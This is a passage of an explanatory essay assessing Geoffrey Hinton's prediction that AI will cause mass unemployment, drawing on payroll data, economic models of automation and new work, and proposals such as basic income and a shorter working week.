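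The last row gives the figure if American employers responded to AI as Danish ones did and the true effect was the largest consistent with the Danish estimates. All four figures are well above zero, but none is close to the many millions of jobs mentioned in some reports of Hinton's prediction.

The payroll study allows a rough upper estimate of how many jobs AI has replaced. In November 2022, about 57% of workers aged 22 to 25 were in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI, and that age group made up less than 10% of the sample. A gap of 21 percentage points in those occupations therefore equals less than 1.2% of all jobs (0.57 × 0.21 × 0.10), or fewer than 1.9 million nationwide. Most of the gap had opened by July 2025. Its growth over the next eleven months equals fewer than 400,000 jobs, an upper limit more than twice the number of cuts that employers blamed on AI in 2026.

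Even 400,000 is probably too high. It rests on the assumptions that AI caused the whole gap and that the ADP sample is typical of the country. It also counts some people twice. If a graduate who would have become an analyst becomes a nurse instead, the exposed group loses a worker and the comparison group gains one, so the gap widens by two jobs even though total employment hasn't changed.

Comparisons between occupations can also understate AI's effect on employment. If AI made employers everywhere more cautious about hiring, exposed and unexposed jobs would decline together, and comparing them would not reveal the shared decline. The ADP records used in the study also don't cover the second half of 2026, when companies released more capable models such as Claude Fable 5.2.

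## Will new work replace the jobs AI takes?

Earlier machines destroyed whole occupations without leaving most people out of work for good, because new kinds of work appeared. The economist David Autor notes in *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?* (2015) that farms employed 41% of American workers in 1900 and 2% in 2000. Hinton expects AI to break this pattern because it could do the new work too. Whether he is right depends mainly on whether there is a large class of work that AI can't do, or that people want other people to do.

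### Hinton's argument for mass unemployment

Hinton made the argument in pieces, in several interviews in late 2025. Put together, it runs roughly like this:

- Machines made human strength "more or less irrelevant" to getting a job, and AI will do the same to intelligence.
- People who lost physical jobs to machines could move into mental work. AI could do any new mental work as well, so the people it displaces will have few jobs to move to.
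- Companies can make their spending on AI pay only by replacing workers.
- AI will therefore cause mass unemployment and raise profits.

Hinton stated his conclusion first, telling the Financial Times in September 2025 that AI would make "a few people much richer and most people poorer" (Ma, 2026, *‘Godfather of AI’ says the technology will create massive unemployment*). He blamed the capitalist system for this rather than AI. On 31 October he told Bloomberg that tech giants' investments couldn't pay off without destroying jobs (Ma, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech giants can’t profit from their astronomical investments*). He compared intelligence with strength in the CNN interview of 28 December.

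Hinton said on Bloomberg that it wasn't clear to him that AI would create jobs as earlier technologies had. In a November 2025 discussion with Senator Bernie Sanders at Georgetown University, he accepted that AI would create some jobs but expected it to eliminate far more, as Fore (2026) reports in *‘Godfather of AI’ says billionaires like Elon Musk are right*.

In January 2026, Fortune republished its article on Hinton's Financial Times interview, and in August 2026 it republished its article on the Georgetown discussion, so his earlier predictions can look new.

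At Georgetown, Hinton also compared forecasting AI to driving in fog. He thought people could see clearly for a year or two, but had "no idea what's going to happen" in ten. By that standard, 2026 was close enough to predict. His prediction of mass unemployment is harder to judge because he gave no date for it. If it is ten years away, then by his own account nobody can foresee it.

### His interviews in autumn 2026

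On 6 October 2026 the podcast host Nayeema Raza asked Hinton which jobs were safest from AI. He recommended plumbing for the next ten years or so, according to 虎嗅's *AI教父”辛顿最新警告：人类可能只剩一两年准备时间* (2026), a Chinese article that mixes his remarks with its author's own. Machines are still much worse at manual work in an unfamiliar space than at handling language or code. He joked that AI would learn to host podcasts before it learned to plumb. He didn't think empathy would protect anyone permanently, because people in some medical tests had found AI's answers more patient and empathetic than a doctor's.

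He also described using GPT to return to the wake-sleep algorithm, a way of training neural networks that he had worked on 30 years earlier. In the past, a professor would have asked a graduate student to write the code and waited a week for results. GPT pointed out a problem with the idea, suggested an experiment and had results within minutes. 虎嗅 concludes that human judgement remains irreplaceable, because Hinton still chose the problem and decided what the results meant. That is true of Hinton, who has been doing this for half a century, but it is less reassuring for graduate students, who would once have been given the coding that GPT did.

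Most of his warnings that autumn were about safety. He wanted regulators to approve the most advanced AI before release, as they do with drugs, and thought there might be only a year or two left to prepare. In a Guardian interview published on 3 November, he said people might turn out to have been better off without AI. He also warned of a large-scale incident that year or the next, such as a temporary blackout of power or financial systems (Booth, 2026, *AI ‘godfather’ Geoffrey Hinton*). A year earlier, when Bloomberg asked whether he would go back and stop AI, he had said he didn't know. He seems to have become gloomier about AI overall, but his view of jobs has changed little, apart from what he conceded about radiologists.

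### Does AI have to replace workers to pay for itself?

Ma reports that in late 2025, analysts expected Microsoft, Meta, Alphabet and Amazon to invest $420 billion in their next fiscal year, up from $360 billion. If the companies spent that much every year, they would eventually have to earn at least as much back every year. The $420 billion is about 4% of the total pay of the American workers in MIT's Iceberg study, which is about $10.3 trillion.

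A company could cover that 4% by dismissing people or by making its existing staff more productive. If AI made every worker 10% more productive, employers could pay 4% of their wage bill for it and still come out ahead without cutting any jobs. Some of the money could come from abroad, from subscriptions, or from new drugs. Hinton's claim that AI can't pay off without replacing labour is therefore too strong.

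A weaker version of the claim is more plausible. Wages are the largest cost in most businesses, so software that replaces staff can command a higher price than software that makes them a little quicker. Hinton told Sanders that the companies were betting on this, and he may well be right about what they hope for. But investors' spending is evidence of what they expect AI to do, and they could be wrong. They also have no special knowledge of how many new jobs will appear elsewhere.

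### The economists' case for new work

The best evidence on the optimists' side is a history of job titles. The US Census Bureau sorts the titles people report into occupations using a list, and adds new titles as they appear. Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024), in *New Frontiers*, used successive editions of the list to find when each kind of work first appeared. They found that about 60% of American workers in 2018 had kinds of jobs that did not exist in 1940, such as wind turbine technician and mental health counsellor.

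Someone who reviewed every job in 1940 to see which ones a machine might take would have missed most of the jobs people do now, because those jobs didn't exist yet. Any list of jobs exposed to AI likewise leaves out future kinds of work, which are much harder to identify than the jobs about to disappear, so forecasts based on such lists are bound to look too bleak.

A new job title can describe work that isn't very new. A wind turbine technician, for example, does much of what other mechanics do. This makes the history more encouraging for displaced workers, because a mechanic can learn to repair turbines more easily than he can learn an unrelated job.

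Economists also explain why the new work appears. When machines make some things cheap, people spend the money they save on things that are still scarce. Suppose a household spends $80 of every $100 on things AI can make and $20 on services that only people can provide. AI then cuts the price of the first group by 90%. Even if the household buys twice as many of those things, they cost only $16, which leaves $84 for the services, more than four times what it spent on them before.

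This is roughly what happened with food. When grain became cheap, people bought cars, holidays and schooling rather than eating ten times as much grain, and other people earned a living by providing those things.

The example depends on who receives the saving. If AI companies compete, prices fall and customers keep the money. If they face little competition, prices stay up and the money becomes profit, so demand for human services depends on what the companies' owners choose to buy. Hinton's "huge rise in profits" requires the second outcome, at least in part. That outcome becomes less likely as more people get access to good, cheap AI.

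People may want some services from a person even when a machine is better at them. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, but people still pay to watch human players. Parents may not want a robot to bring up their children, even if it would do the job well. A defendant may insist that a human decide whether he goes to prison.

Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, made a related argument in September 2026, distinguishing the tasks in a job from its purpose. 快科技's *黄仁勋驳斥AI教父辛顿：我爱他 但我恨他的预测* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology news site, reports his view that even if AI writes 90% of the code, a software engineer's purpose is still to invent products and solve real problems. He expects AI to create more jobs than it destroys in the long run, but accepts that some people may first lose tasks, income or bargaining power, and that new opportunities may not appear straight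 away. Huang has a reason to be reassuring, because Nvidia sells the chips that AI runs on. The larger weakness in his argument is that engineers would still be needed for this purpose only if AI can't also invent the products.

### When automation outruns new work

New work has not always kept up with automation, even when machines were much less capable than today's AI. In *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo treat the labour market as a race between automation, which takes tasks away from people, and the creation of new tasks for them to do. They estimated both effects from changes in the share of each American industry's income that went to workers.

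| Period | Yearly loss of labour demand from automation | Yearly gain from new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1947–1987 | 0.48% | 0.47% |
| 1987–2017 | 0.70% | 0.35% |

For 40 years, the effects of automation and new tasks almost cancelled out. Over the next 30, automation sped up and new tasks appeared more slowly, leaving a net loss of 0.35% a year. By the end, employers paid about 10% less in wages for the same output (0.9965³⁰ ≈ 0.90) than if the two effects had stayed balanced.

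These estimates are indirect. If a few companies came to dominate an industry and its workers received a smaller share as a result, some of that decline could appear in the table as automation. Still, Autor and his colleagues found a similar pattern in patents. Since 1980, inventions that automate work have reduced demand for labour more strongly than before, while the positive effect of inventions that help people do their work has not grown to match.

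AI could tilt the race further by shortening the time for which new work stays human. If new work creates n jobs a year, and each lasts T years before a machine can do it, then the number of people in such jobs settles at

N = n × T

Suppose one million people move into new kinds of work each year. If it takes 40 years before machines can do that work, 40 million people have jobs in it. If AI takes five years, only five million do, unless new work appears eight times as fast. In the history Autor describes, machines took a long time to take over new work because each one had to be designed for its task. A general system that learns from documents and recordings might need little more than examples of people doing the work.

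One reply is that AI may also raise n, by making it much cheaper to invent products and start companies. Another is that very new work has few examples to learn from and no agreed way to judge the results, and the AI of late 2026 does worst at work like that. Both replies are reasonable, but neither shows that n would rise by as much as T fell.

### What happens to wages if AI can do everything?

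Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh considered the extreme case in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), where AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI that can do every task a person can. In their model, work consists of tasks of varying complexity, and machines become able to do the simpler ones first.

Automation can raise wages as long as there are some tasks machines can't do. Machines produce more and more of everything else, and their output is worth more when combined with the work that only people can do. If there are always enough harder tasks left for people, wages may rise forever. But if there is a hardest task and machines learn to do it, wages collapse. Wages can also fall before then if automation pushes people out of their old tasks faster than the economy builds the machines and other capital for them to work with.

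The collapse happens because a machine's cost sets a ceiling on pay. If AI can do an hour of an accountant's work for $3, no employer who cares only about the work will pay a person more than $3 for it. People would still have jobs, as economists sometimes point out, because computing power is limited and its owners would use it where it earns most, leaving the rest of the work to people. But those jobs might not pay enough to live on.

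On this theory, Hinton should be predicting very low pay rather than unemployment. In practice, very low pay can lead to unemployment. The federal minimum wage is $7.25 an hour, so an American employer can't legally hire the accountant for $3 an hour, and she might not take the job anyway.

In the model, wages can look healthy until quite late. Even 20 years of rising wages, while AI took over one task after another, would be consistent with both the good and the bad scenario. The long rise in wages since the Industrial Revolution is therefore weaker evidence against Hinton than it first appears, because no machine in that period came close to doing everything.

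### Is there enough work that AI can't or mustn't do?

Hinton, Autor and Korinek could all accept most of the economics above and still expect different futures if they disagreed about whether there will be a large class of valued work that AI can't do or that people keep doing anyway.

Physical work is the most obvious candidate to replace the jobs AI takes, and Hinton's own comparison with strength supports this. Machines took over lifting and pulling but left people plenty of work that required hands and some judgment about how to use them. If AI made intelligence as easy to obtain as machines made strength, jobs such as plumbing would still need a person to do the physical work.

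Plumbing is too small a trade to absorb many white-collar workers. The United States has about half a million plumbers and pipefitters. If people in only 1% of the country's 31.9 million white-collar jobs retrained as plumbers, the number of plumbers would rise by over 60%. Most of the newcomers would struggle to find enough work, and the pay of existing plumbers would fall. Other physical jobs would absorb some people too, but the same thing would happen in each of them unless demand grew. Hinton also expects plumbing to remain safe for only about ten years.

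Work that people prefer to get from a person could last longer, because better robots wouldn't replace it. This depends on why they prefer a person. A patient who wants a doctor with time to listen may be just as happy with AI that listens, and Hinton's remark about empathy applies to her. But AI will not satisfy a patient who wants another human being to know that he is dying, however well it listens.

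Surveys don't measure how much people would pay for service from a person. The customers who told Gartner that they must be able to reach a person weren't paying separately for that. Suppose a dentist's receptionist costs $160 a day and deals with 20 patients. If software could do everything she does, keeping her would add $8 to each visit. Some patients would pay that, but others would go to a cheaper dentist.

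Workers could do well even if the protected work were smaller than today's labour market. Suppose AI did everything else, and people spent a fifth of all income on work they insisted a person do. If labour were the only cost of that work, wages would fall from just under half of national income to 20%. Total pay would still be about a fifth higher than today if AI had also tripled national income (0.2 × 3 = 0.6, against 0.5), but about a fifth lower if AI had only doubled it.

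Profits could therefore rise sharply, as Hinton expects, without making most people poorer. But some workers could still lose out. High pay for nurses, musicians and judges would not much help a 55-year-old man who has spent his career processing insurance claims and has no skill at that kind of work.

Nobody has good evidence on how large this class of work would be, because AI is not yet capable enough for people to have to choose. In late 2026 the best models still couldn't meet an employer's standard across ordinary office work, so for now the class is very large. The historical evidence supports the economists while that remains true, but it is little help in predicting what happens afterwards.

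### Basic income, shorter weeks and fewer data centres

If AI takes away people's wages, one response is a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whether or not they work. Hinton told the BBC in May 2024 that he had advised the British government to consider it. By September 2025 he thought it inadequate. Ma reports that he told the Financial Times it "won't deal with human dignity", because people also value having a job. The two positions are compatible, since a payment can cover housing and food without giving people something to do.

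Paying $1,000 a month to about 270 million American adults would also cost $3.2 trillion a year, roughly a tenth of national output. Most federal revenue now comes from personal income and payroll taxes, which would shrink if wages fell, so the government would have to tax profits much more heavily or own part of the companies. By June 2026 Sanders was promoting a plan to give the public a 50% stake in AI companies, according to CNN's *The Source with Kaitlan Collins* (2026).

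On the December broadcast with Hinton, Sanders suggested sharing out the remaining work by shortening the working week without cutting pay if technology makes workers much more productive. He didn't say how many hours people should work. Going from 40 hours to 32 at the same weekly pay raises the cost of an hour's work by 25%, so employers would pay no more for the same output once output per hour had also risen by 25%. If output per hour keeps growing at the latest American rate of 2.1% a year, that would take about 11 years. Fore notes that Huang expects AI to lead to a four-day week.

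A shorter work week helps if employers still need people for something, but it would do nothing for a worker whose whole job AI can do. If Congress imposed it before productivity had risen enough to make up for the lost hours, it would make her even more expensive compared with the software.

On CNN, Sanders also called for a moratorium on new data centres, mainly to slow AI down while Congress worked out how people without jobs would get health care and pay their rent. Scarcer computing power would make AI more expensive to run, so employers could pay people higher wages before replacing them with AI saved money. But companies could build data centres in other countries, and existing AI would keep working. In October 2026 Hinton rejected the choice between racing ahead and stopping. He compared regulation to a steering wheel rather than a brake, according to 虎嗅, and wanted governments to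 use taxes and incentives so that companies make money from things that are good for society. He has not explained in detail which taxes would make employing a person more profitable than replacing one.
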